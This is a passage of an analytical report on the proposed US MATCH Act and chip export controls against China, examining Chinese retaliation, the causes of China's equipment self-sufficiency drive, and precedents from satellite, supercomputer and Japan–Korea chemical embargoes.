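Japan faces the same deadline, and IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect. The Japanese government has been much less vocal than the Dutch government. It adopted its own controls in 2023 and said they were not aimed at any particular country. The bill would make that position harder to maintain, because matching the American rules would mean restricting China by name.

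Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota worried that China would cut off minerals needed to make cars.

### China's threats and what it has already done

China's Commerce Ministry says the bill would seriously disrupt international trade and the chip supply chain. It has promised to follow the legislation closely, assess its effect on Chinese interests and take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, 观察者网 reported. The ministry did not say what those measures would be.

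China has prepared a legal basis for retaliation. On 7 April 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations against foreign laws that apply outside the country that passed them. The regulations allow countermeasures when such a law violates international law and harms China's interests. The MATCH Act is the kind of law they cover. Baumgartner had introduced it five days earlier, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since governments rarely draft regulations that quickly.

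On 5 August China retaliated in a dispute with the US Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on exports of drones and their components to the US, and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that use foreign software. It also punished seven American organisations that it accused of helping to carry out US measures, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called its response "generally restrained" and promised further measures if the US added restrictions (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)). On 17 November China again threatened countermeasures, over a US rule on remote access to AI chips.

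The case of those seven organisations is a worrying precedent for ASML, because China could use the same reasoning to punish it for obeying an American order to stop servicing SMIC's machines. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described the company as at risk of being squeezed between the two countries, with up to $9 billion in sales at stake. But heavy penalties on ASML would also endanger whatever sales and servicing the law still allowed, so Beijing has good reason to target American companies first.

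China's strongest leverage is probably its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in lasers and in powerful magnets, including those that move the wafer inside a lithography machine. China processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. That October it announced that foreign-made goods would also need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The US uses the same technique to control foreign machines with American parts, a practice Beijing condemns as "long-arm jurisdiction". China suspended the October rule for a year after Trump and President Xi met in Busan. The results of trade talks in May 2026 also included looser rare earth controls, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

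Restrictions on rare earths are a powerful threat because they could stop production at companies that have nothing to do with chipmaking equipment. But they also encourage other countries to open mines and processing plants. By Fouquet's reasoning, China would lose this advantage if it imposed such restrictions too often.

The Netherlands has already experienced Chinese retaliation over another company. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages within weeks. The Dutch suspended their order in November 2025, but Sjoerdsma was still trying to settle the disputes over Nexperia and ASML when he visited Beijing in July 2026, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes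 on trade visit to China* (2026). If the Netherlands complied with the MATCH Act, it would have to expect similar retaliation, and if it refused, the US would impose the controls itself.

Chinese officials object that the export controls harm Chinese companies, while People's Daily Online calls the controls a "self-defeating trap" for Washington. Both can be true if the controls hurt China at first and benefit it later. Still, Beijing's objections suggest that foreign machines remain valuable to China, since it would have little reason to resist a cutoff if it expected only to gain from one.

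Some Chinese commentary also indirectly supports Fouquet. 观察者网 treated his offer to keep selling older machines as a ploy to keep China dependent and slow its own development, which is much the same effect he says the sales would have. However, an editor's suspicion does not show that the sales would have that effect.

### Questions of fact behind the positions

Whether stricter controls would work is disputed, and the answer depends on what caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, how close China is to making good lithography machines of its own, and what would happen to its fabs if foreign sales and servicing stopped. Evidence about these questions cannot show who should license ASML's exports.

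## Did export controls cause China's self-sufficiency drive?

Fouquet's warning could mean that export controls started China's self-sufficiency drive, that they sped up a drive the government had already begun, or that they persuaded Chinese chipmakers to join it after years of buying foreign machines while the government urged them to buy Chinese ones. Lifting the controls might end the drive if they started it, but if they only persuaded the chipmakers, the government will continue regardless of what ASML sells.

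### What each explanation predicts

If the controls caused the drive, China's spending and its purchases of local equipment should have jumped after the controls began, and should have grown most for the tools Chinese fabs can no longer import. If the drive has other causes, it should appear in plans and budgets from before the controls, and Chinese companies should also be replacing tools they can still buy abroad.

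The test is imprecise, partly because the controls came in stages. The US cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American chips in April 2018. It restricted Huawei in 2019, SMIC in December 2020 and all advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. So writers may disagree about whether an event in 2021 came before or after the controls.

Companies also react to controls they expect but don't yet face. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, involving more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, as Gregory Allen points out in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but the company had seen what happened to ZTE. A fab that replaces an unrestricted tool may therefore still be responding to controls.

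### China's plans and funds before 2018

In a 2006 science plan, China's government called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and launched a set of "mega projects" to pursue it. Allen says these early policies were less well funded than the later ones.

Much more money followed in 2014, when the government set up a national chip fund, often called the Big Fund. Its first round came to about $20 billion, according to Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service. In 2015 the fund invested in AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes etching tools. That year's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for Chinese-made chips to take 70 percent of the home market by 2025. A technical roadmap published in September 2015 added targets for equipment:

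| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes | Before 2020 |
| Chinese companies supply half of 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 |
| Chinese companies supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes | Before 2025 |
| China makes its own immersion machines | Before 2025 |
| China makes its own EUV machines | Before 2030 |

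China's 2006 plan and 2015 targets came before the controls of 2018 and later, so those controls did not start the drive. The plans also raise doubts about the generation gap that Fouquet recommends, because China wrote them while the US was following a similar policy. A government review had set out that policy as early as 2002, and the US followed it until 2022.

Fouquet could fairly reply that the plans achieved little while foreign machines were easy to buy. The government had wanted Chinese tools for well over a decade, but in 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 10 to 15 percent of the equipment that fabs in China bought. The research firm Bernstein, which Allen cites, judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment.

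### How Beijing and the chipmakers responded

Chinese leaders cited the ZTE case to justify a harder push for self-reliance, and the central government told local governments to do everything in their power to support the chip industry. The case also made a strong impression on executives such as Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, who said in May 2018 that advanced mobile payments were of little use to a country without its own chips and operating systems.

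The Big Fund's second round, in 2019, raised about $28 billion, 40 percent more than the first. Its third, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($49 billion), 75 percent more than the second. This fits the view that controls made Beijing spend more. But the rounds came every five years, and the chip industry had grown in between, so the fund would probably have grown somewhat without controls.

Supporters of controls sometimes overstate the evidence that Beijing was acting on its own. Allen notes that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls, but this was three years after the ZTE case and a few months after the US had restricted SMIC. The support for AMEC in 2015 is much better evidence.

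Chipmakers' shift to Chinese equipment is easier to connect to the controls. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". The employee said this changed in 2023, when US restrictions left the fabs no choice. This is the account of one anonymous person from a company that gained from the change, but YMTC's campaign shows the same shift at another chipmaker several years earlier. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that YMTC now wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese, though it still depends on foreign ones for its most advanced memory chips.

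### The rule that half of new equipment must be Chinese

By late 2025, Beijing had begun requiring chipmakers that want approval to build or expand a plant to show, from their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published this rule, but three people described it to Reuters, whose report Daily Sabah ran as *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Officials usually reject applications that fall short, though they are more flexible about advanced production lines, because Chinese companies do not yet make everything those lines need. They would like a much higher share than half, and eventually want plants that use only Chinese equipment.

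The rule that new Chinese fabs must buy half their equipment domestically has led fabs to choose Chinese tools even where American, Japanese, Korean and European ones are still available. The rule would still apply if Congress dropped the MATCH Act, so the self-sufficiency drive depends less on export controls now than it may have in 2023.

The rule also suggests that fear of a cutoff had not fully persuaded the fabs, since officials would otherwise have had little need for a quota. The rule most affects fabs that make ordinary chips, which have less reason than SMIC to expect a cutoff, as the buy-or-build calculation above would predict.

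The cause of the rule itself is harder to determine. Beijing might have introduced it anyway once Chinese tools were good enough, since the 2015 roadmap already had numerical targets for local equipment. Or Beijing might have kept relying on subsidies if the US had not shown how easily it could cut off a supplier.

### How much equipment Chinese fabs buy at home

Estimates of the domestic share differ, mostly because they count different things. Allen calculated 9.6 percent by value for 2023, while Bernstein put it at 15 percent. The 14 percent mentioned earlier falls between these. For 2025, the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei published two figures, 23 percent by value and 35 percent by number of tools. 이 (2026) explains the difference in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, and Wang (2026) gives the previous year's figure in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*.

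| Period | Chinese share | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% | Value of purchases | Allen |
| 2023 | 15% | Value of purchases | Bernstein |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 21% | Market share | Caixin Global |
| 2025 | 23% | Value of purchases | 이 |
| 2024 | 25% | Tools installed | Wang |
| 2025 | 35% | Tools installed | Wang, 이 |

The two figures for 2025 are compatible if Chinese tools are cheaper. If they make up 35 percent of tools but 23 percent of spending, the average Chinese tool costs about 55 percent as much as the average foreign one. This is partly because Chinese companies charge less for similar tools and partly because they make few of the most expensive kinds.

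This assumes that the 35 percent covers all the tools in Chinese fabs, which is hard to believe. Suppose that a quarter of those tools were Chinese-made at the end of 2024. If half of the tools added in 2025 were Chinese-made, the total number of tools would have to grow by two-thirds that year for the share to reach 35 percent. Even if every new tool were Chinese-made, the total would have to grow by 15 percent. The figure more likely covers only the tools that fabs installed during the year, in which case the estimate that about two-thirds of the machines in Chinese fabs are foreign would be too low.

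By value, the domestic share rose from between 10 and 15 percent in 2023 to about 23 percent in 2025. This is a large increase for two years, and it followed the broad controls of 2022 and 2023, as we would expect if Fouquet is right. But some of it may be an after-effect of stockpiling. If Chinese toolmakers sell 10 units and foreign ones sell 50, the domestic share is 17 percent. If foreign sales then fall to 40 because the fabs' warehouses are full, the share rises to 20 percent without any growth in Chinese sales.

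### Which tools China has replaced

Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, track Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market. Their figures for 2025, in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), differ enormously by type of tool. In 2023 the Chinese share of purchases in China was three times the Chinese share of the world market, so multiplying by three gives a rough idea of the share at home:

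| Type of tool | Chinese share of world market, 2025 | Rough share of Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing (planarization) | 12.6% | 38% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 31% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 29% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Below 1% |

The last column assumes that China buys about a third of the world's tools of each type and that Chinese toolmakers sell almost nothing abroad. Figures for narrower categories can be quite different. For example, analysts cited by Reuters put China's self-sufficiency at roughly 50 percent in cleaning equipment and in tools that remove photoresist. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* describes the same general pattern, in which Chinese shares are rising in etching, deposition and polishing but China still depends on foreign companies for lithography.

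At first sight, the pattern of replacement contradicts the view that export controls caused the drive. Lithography has faced the longest and strictest restrictions, yet China has replaced almost none of its foreign lithography machines. In the categories where China has replaced the most foreign tools, the Chinese tools went largely to fabs making older chips, which could still legally buy foreign tools. In 2024, Allen found that Chinese toolmakers sold almost exclusively to such fabs.

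However, governments restrict lithography machines because they are hard to copy, so China's slow progress on them doesn't mean it has tried less. Allen, drawing on Bernstein's analysis, concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does. Differences in progress between tools are therefore much better evidence of how hard each tool is to build than of why China is building it.

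The US did not restrict the equipment used to make solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Naura, which makes chipmaking tools, is also a leading supplier of solar equipment. So Chinese industrial policy can work without foreign pressure when the machines are simple enough, and ASML's continued presence would not have been enough to prevent a similar outcome in simpler chipmaking tools.

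### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose 30 percent to 16 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion), and AMEC's rose 44 percent to 5 billion yuan. A year later, nine of the ten toolmakers listed on Chinese stock exchanges were still growing, by 13.9 to 49.1 percent (Hsiao, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, 2026). AMEC plans to offer more than 100 types of equipment within five years (TechNode, *China’s AMEC targets more than 100 high-end semiconductor equipment types*, 2026).

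SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker owned by the city government, was founded in 2021, two years after the US restricted Huawei. That makes it a better candidate for a company that exists because of the controls. But the city had other reasons to want a local equipment industry, so the timing alone doesn't show that the controls led to SiCarrier's founding.

Sales growth is also a poor measure of the controls' effect, because the whole industry has been booming. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes the growth to investment in AI and new memory fabs as well as to the replacement of imports. Chen adds that a worldwide shortage of equipment has sent some Chinese buyers to local suppliers. A fab that buys from Naura because a foreign company cannot deliver for a year is not responding to export controls.

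Allen collected research spending figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that spending grew very fast from 2015 onward, both before and after the US began restricting exports. The growth rate fell somewhat after 2021, whereas we would expect it to have risen if the 2022 controls had set off a research boom. However, the figures end in 2024 and leave out Huawei's own toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.

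He offers two explanations. The first is that the early controls made Chinese chipmakers want local tools but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and hire American experts. The 2022 and 2023 controls then cut off much of that help, when the toolmakers already had about as much money and attention as they could use. The second is that Chinese fabs were so busy stockpiling foreign machines that they temporarily bought fewer local ones.

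Allen's main point is that export controls can increase China's desire for local equipment without increasing its ability to make it. This is a fair objection to Fouquet's analogy of people in a desert who start growing their own food when they get none, because the controls may also block the parts and tools needed to make the equipment.

Naura has still kept advancing. When the 2023 restrictions stopped Lam Research from servicing some of its equipment in China, Naura developed replacements for worn parts that hold the wafer in place in Lam's machines. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 or 2021. Its etching tools had recently gone into use in 14 nm production, and SMIC was testing them on a 7 nm line. One of Reuters' sources said Naura progressed this quickly because the rule on domestic equipment forced it to.

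Other accounts, including the CSIS report on China's localization drive quoted earlier, put more weight on the controls. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* describes an industry working to a compressed timetable. CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape* credits both state money and foreign restrictions. The Chinese economist Liu Gang, however, said that China would reach its goal "with or without external blockades", in Global Times' *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). Liu was speaking to a state newspaper and had an obvious reason to credit Chinese resolve over American pressure, but the plans of 2006 and 2015 give his view some support.

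### What happened to the companies that lost American suppliers

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of export controls by comparing Chinese companies that lost access to American goods with similar ones that did not. This removes some other influences, such as subsidies that both groups received.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined how Chinese companies changed their suppliers after the US put them on export control lists. They matched 732 Chinese organisations on three of these lists with a database of business relationships, then compared the companies on the lists with other Chinese companies, before and after each listing.

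After a listing, the targeted companies formed 49 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than expected from the comparison group. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about 35 percent, which would take a company from 40 percent Chinese suppliers to 54 percent. The total number of suppliers hardly changed, so Chinese companies were replacing American ones.

This is good evidence that controls make the targeted companies buy more at home. It cannot show that controls started the drive, because the comparison removes the effect of any policy that affected all Chinese companies equally. It may also understate the effect on unlisted chipmakers that switched out of fear, as YMTC did in 2019, because they are in the comparison group. The study covers every industry, counts relationships rather than the value of purchases, and has only 211 yearly observations of targeted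 companies, against about 271,000 of others.

The targeted companies turned to suppliers in allied countries as well as Chinese ones. Revenue rose by 14 to 17 percent at the allied-country suppliers that already sold to them. Crosignani and colleagues mention ASML as an example of such a supplier.

Bonnet and colleagues found a much larger shift in chipmaking equipment. Using monthly trade figures from 2017 to August 2024, they compared exports of products the US had restricted with exports of unrestricted products and exports to unrestricted destinations. The US controls increased equipment exports to China from the EU, Japan and other suppliers outside the US by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU and 65 percent for Japan. American equipment exports did not fall significantly.

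In the first years after October 2022, Chinese fabs responded to the controls partly by importing more, especially from Europe. Fouquet's argument would not lead us to expect this, but the increase doesn't refute it. When one country imposes controls, buyers can still turn to suppliers elsewhere, while the MATCH Act is meant to close off those alternatives. Fear of Dutch and Japanese controls may also explain much of the rush to import. Trade figures cannot separate stockpiling from ordinary demand, and they don't cover what fabs bought from Naura or AMEC.

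### Whether controls led to more research

A 2007 US rule on exports to China offers something close to an experiment. Officials planned to restrict 77 categories of goods with possible military uses but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped goods. The main sample has about 10,400 companies and runs to 2013.

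Importers of the restricted goods bought 89.5 percent less of them from the US after the rule. Their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, relative to the other importers. Private companies accounted for most of the response. The sample included too few state-owned companies to show whether they behaved differently.

Patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent among Chinese companies that supplied similar goods to the affected importers. The absolute increase was small, about 0.07 applications per company per year from a starting point near 0.02. This is the most relevant result for chipmaking because these suppliers are in much the same position as a toolmaker whose customers can no longer buy from ASML or Lam.

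The study has weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues match the companies more closely, the rise in research spending is no longer statistically significant, although the rise in patents remains so. They identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records and had to assume the same relationships existed earlier. The 2006 science plan may also have directed more money to some of the restricted technologies at the same time, in which case the comparison would overstate the rule's effect. Companies can also apply for patents without having built a working machine.

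*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion about companies that the US targeted by name. It compared 182 companies on the Entity List with similar ones in a sample of about 28,000, using patents filed from 2006 to 2021. The targeted companies filed fewer patents after their listing, and other inventors cited those patents less often. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

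That detail helps explain why the two results differ. The importers of 2007 lost access to certain products but could still work with American researchers, while many companies on the Entity List lost their research partners as well. Export controls may therefore encourage research when they restrict only goods, but may hold it back when they also restrict contact with experts.

The studies also agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply knowledge to the sanctioned ones, although they fell in the sanctioned fields themselves. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), however, found no significant change in applications by Chinese inventors in restricted fields. The only significant change there was a fall of 12 to 40 percent in American applications for Chinese patents.

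These results suggest opposing effects on a company like Naura. Like the suppliers in the 2007 study, it gains customers when fabs lose their foreign suppliers. But the US has also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, which makes them more like the companies on the Entity List. One study's patent data end in 2013 and the other's in 2021, so neither covers the controls of October 2022 or later. No one has yet measured how much sooner China will have competitive equipment because of those controls.

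### Why lithography may not follow the same pattern

Most of the evidence that controls changed what Chinese fabs buy concerns tools other than lithography machines. Chinese companies still held only 0.2 percent of the world lithography market in 2025, seven years after the ZTE case and six years after the Netherlands stopped EUV exports.

Demand for Chinese lithography equipment seems to be growing. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total. But the average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000. An immersion machine from ASML costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

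Even the rule on domestic equipment puts little pressure on fabs to buy less from ASML. Lithography takes up well under half of a fab's equipment budget, so if officials count all equipment together, a fab can reach 50 percent with Chinese tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing, and still buy every lithography machine from abroad.

The MATCH Act would remove that option for immersion machines, which would push fabs towards a Chinese lithography company in a way the quota does not. Fabs that wanted to switch etching and cleaning tools could turn to Chinese companies that already had usable ones, whereas the effect of a lithography ban depends much more on whether a Chinese company can offer a machine that works.

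## What earlier technology embargoes did to suppliers and buyers

Fouquet predicts that a buyer who loses hope of getting technology from a foreign supplier will create a strong competitor. Three earlier restrictions partly test this prediction. In 1999 the US resumed controlling commercial satellites as munitions. In 2015 it blocked exports of Intel's best processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. Rivals or buyers gained ground after each restriction, but the restriction was often not the main reason.

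### Satellites that Europe sold as free of US parts

From 1976, the US mostly controlled commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), but in 1996 it moved them to a list with looser controls. After two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, investigators accused the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, of helping China find out why. Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, and put satellites back under ITAR from 1999 (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*).

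Foreign customers then had to wait months for State Department licences. A European manufacturer that used a controlled American part in a satellite also needed US permission to launch it from China, a requirement no other country imposed.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, without parts controlled by ITAR, the US arms export rules. Alcatel's share of the satellite market rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reported that the company's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building an ITAR-free satellite for an Indonesian operator to launch on a Chinese rocket. An executive at Com Dev, which makes satellite components, told the magazine that the company now bought less from the US because licences took too long.

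Two studies for the US military measured what happened to market shares: the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) and *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2008), by Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, were the main American satellite export.

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
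|---|---|---|---|
| US share of satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| US share of geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| US share of the geostationary market | 68% (1995–1999) | 58% (2000–2006) | Van Atta and colleagues |
| EU share of the geostationary market | 19% (1995–1999) | 28% (2000–2006) | Van Atta and colleagues |

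The steepest fall was in revenue, which is also the least reliable evidence against the rule. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. The US share had already dropped to 52 percent in 1999–2001, when most launches were of satellites ordered before the rule changed. So about half of the fall, 11 of the 21 percentage points, probably had other causes. One was the end of a building boom in the late 1990s, when American companies supplied large fleets of low-orbit satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, both of which then went bankrupt.

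The companies' own estimates also leave much of the fall unexplained. If US manufacturers had kept 63 percent of the market, they would have earned about $2 billion more a year in 2002–2006. The companies surveyed by the Air Force Research Laboratory blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, or roughly $0.6 billion a year, across all space products. They could not count customers who never asked them for a bid, but they also had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted looser rules. The government had refused fewer than 1 percent of licence applications, and most of the damage came from delays.

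Official studies disagreed about how much to blame the rule. The Air Force laboratory concluded that it had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build up their own space industries. Van Atta and colleagues found "little quantitative evidence" that it had hurt the main US manufacturers abroad. Only one major customer, the Canadian operator Telesat, had left those manufacturers for good. But the researchers thought the rule had probably spurred foreign governments to develop their own industries, and that it had failed if its purpose was to hold China back. According to an industry forecast at the time, China would build all sixteen of its planned satellites itself.

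The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that keeping satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) put American companies at a disadvantage without a noticeable benefit to security, because buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reported that 128 organisations believed US controls had helped create foreign competitors. It also repeated old figures on falling market share that were badly out of date, since the US share of revenue had reached 69 percent in 2013, according to Hoffner. Satellites were still under ITAR that year, so the rule had not prevented a full recovery.

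Thales Alenia Space stopped calling its satellites ITAR-free after the State Department found that American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. The satellites had in fact contained American parts controlled as munitions. When the US loosened its satellite export rules for most countries in 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China.

### Intel processors and China's fastest computer

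In early 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying four Chinese organisations, citing concerns about nuclear research. One was the centre in Guangzhou that ran Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It scored 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), almost three times as much as Tianhe-2, using only Chinese processors. Each processor was about as fast as Intel's newest comparable chip, according to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016). TaihuLight stayed on top for two years (Lafayette, *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*).

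China had started work on TaihuLight's chip well before the refusal, so the machine is weaker evidence that the embargo backfired than it first appears. The research centre that built TaihuLight had used an earlier processor from the same series in a machine it completed in 2011. Neither that centre nor the one in Wuxi that runs TaihuLight was among the four organisations. Feldman judged that the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timing.

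Tianhe-2 is a better test, because its operators did lose their supplier. Observers had expected new Intel chips to take it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Instead, the Chinese military university that had developed Tianhe-2 had to design a replacement chip. In September 2016 the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the world supercomputer ranking, listed the university's plan for a machine of about 100 petaflops in 2017 (*International HPC Activities*). The upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the ranking in June 2018 with 61 petaflops, and it still used its old Intel processors alongside the new Chinese accelerators. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the centre's upgrade by two years or more, but it also left China with another supercomputer chip of its own.

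The embargo may have had a larger effect on what China planned next. Dongarra described the mood after 2015 as "anything but from the US" and reported that China's next generation of supercomputers would use no American chips.

TaihuLight calculated quickly but was slow to fetch data from memory, and it reached only 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak on a test that depends on memory. Programmers also had to rewrite their software to use most of each chip, and one climate model grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. A state laboratory can accept these drawbacks more easily than a company can. In 2016, Intel processors still ran 91 percent of the world's 500 fastest systems, a third of which were in China.

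The processor was also a 28 nm chip. Fabs normally print the finest layers of such chips with immersion machines, which no Chinese company could supply. China therefore almost certainly used foreign lithography machines to make its replacement for the American chip, and the MATCH Act would take away those machines.

### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

On 4 July 2019 Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for exports of three materials to South Korea, as CISTEC (2019), a Japanese export-control centre, explains. Exporters then needed a separate licence for each contract. The materials were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in flexible displays. Japan said South Korea had been careless about where such goods ended up. Many news reports instead described the move as retaliation for Korean court rulings on forced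 labour during the Second World War.

South Korea seemed very exposed to Japan's export restrictions. In the first five months of 2019, it had bought 94 percent of its fluorinated polyimide, 92 percent of its photoresist and 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019).

South Korea quickly replaced the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compares Japan's exports of the restricted materials with its exports of similar products and its exports to other countries. It estimates that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the first three months, and these exports were still low in 2021. South Korea's total imports of the chemical barely changed, because it bought more from Taiwan and the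 US. Among Korean companies, Soulbrain doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid and SK Materials began producing the gas, ETNews reported. Japan's total exports of hydrogen fluoride did not fall significantly.

The Korean companies seem to have had most of the necessary knowledge already. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that companies able to make the restricted materials responded to the controls by building more production capacity and selling more, but did not spend more on research. A restriction helps local producers most when, as here, they lack customers more than skill.

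South Korea, by contrast, did not develop a substitute for Japanese photoresist in the short run. Japan restricted only the kinds used for the most advanced chips, chiefly those for EUV machines. Three Japanese companies controlled roughly 90 percent of the market for EUV photoresist, according to The Japan Times (2019). Samsung turned to a factory in Belgium, and South Korean imports of Belgian photoresist rose to about ten times their expected level. The increase was from a small base, since Belgium had sold South Korea only $4 million of photoresist in 2018, compared with $398 million from Japan. The Belgian factory was also a joint venture with JSR, one of the three Japanese companies, so Samsung got around Japan's export controls but still depended on a Japanese supplier.

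South Korea imported more photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan in 2020 than in 2019, which ETNews attributed to a boom in South Korea's chip industry. But these totals include many unrestricted products. The restricted photoresist made up less than 1 percent of its customs category by weight, so the totals are a poor measure of how much of it South Korea imported. Japan also began allowing bulk licences again for some photoresist in December 2019, which removed much of the pressure to find a replacement.

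Kim (2024) argues that Japan didn't restrict any of the three materials in practice, and that Korean chipmakers were responding to the threat that it might. This explanation fits photoresist well but is harder to believe for hydrogen fluoride, because trade in it nearly stopped at first. Korean buyers would have had to leave their Japanese suppliers faster than Japanese officials could issue licences.

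South Korea's government also spent heavily on local production, so the controls were not the only new influence on Korean suppliers. Koo, a political scientist at Seoul National University, thinks ideology shaped this policy more than science did.

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023 as relations improved. Makioka and Zhang's trade figures end in May 2021, so they cannot show whether Korean chipmakers went back to Japanese hydrogen fluoride. The chipmakers may not have switched back entirely, because Korean producers had already paid for their new plants and the chipmakers had already tested the Korean product.

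### Which case lithography resembles

The results in each case depended partly on whether the buyer had another supplier, how hard the product was to make, how large the buyer's market was, and how complete the cutoff was.

| Product | Other suppliers | Difficulty | Buyer's market | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | European companies | High, but Europe already made them | Large worldwide, small in China | Total for China, delays for others |
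| Supercomputer chips | Chinese state laboratories | High, but foreign machines could print them | A few state-funded computers | Total for four organisations |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Taiwanese, American and Korean companies | Moderate | A large chip industry, but only $73 million a year from Japan | A licence for each contract |
| EUV photoresist | Almost none outside Japanese companies | Very high | A few advanced chipmakers | A licence for each contract, partly eased within six months |
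| Immersion machines under the MATCH Act | Only Nikon, which the bill also covers | Very high | 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 | Nearly total for Chinese-owned fabs |

Buyers switched suppliers fastest when someone else already made the product. Satellite operators could buy from European suppliers, and Korean chipmakers could buy hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan or from a Korean company. Chinese fabs have no such alternative if the Netherlands and Japan both comply with the MATCH Act.

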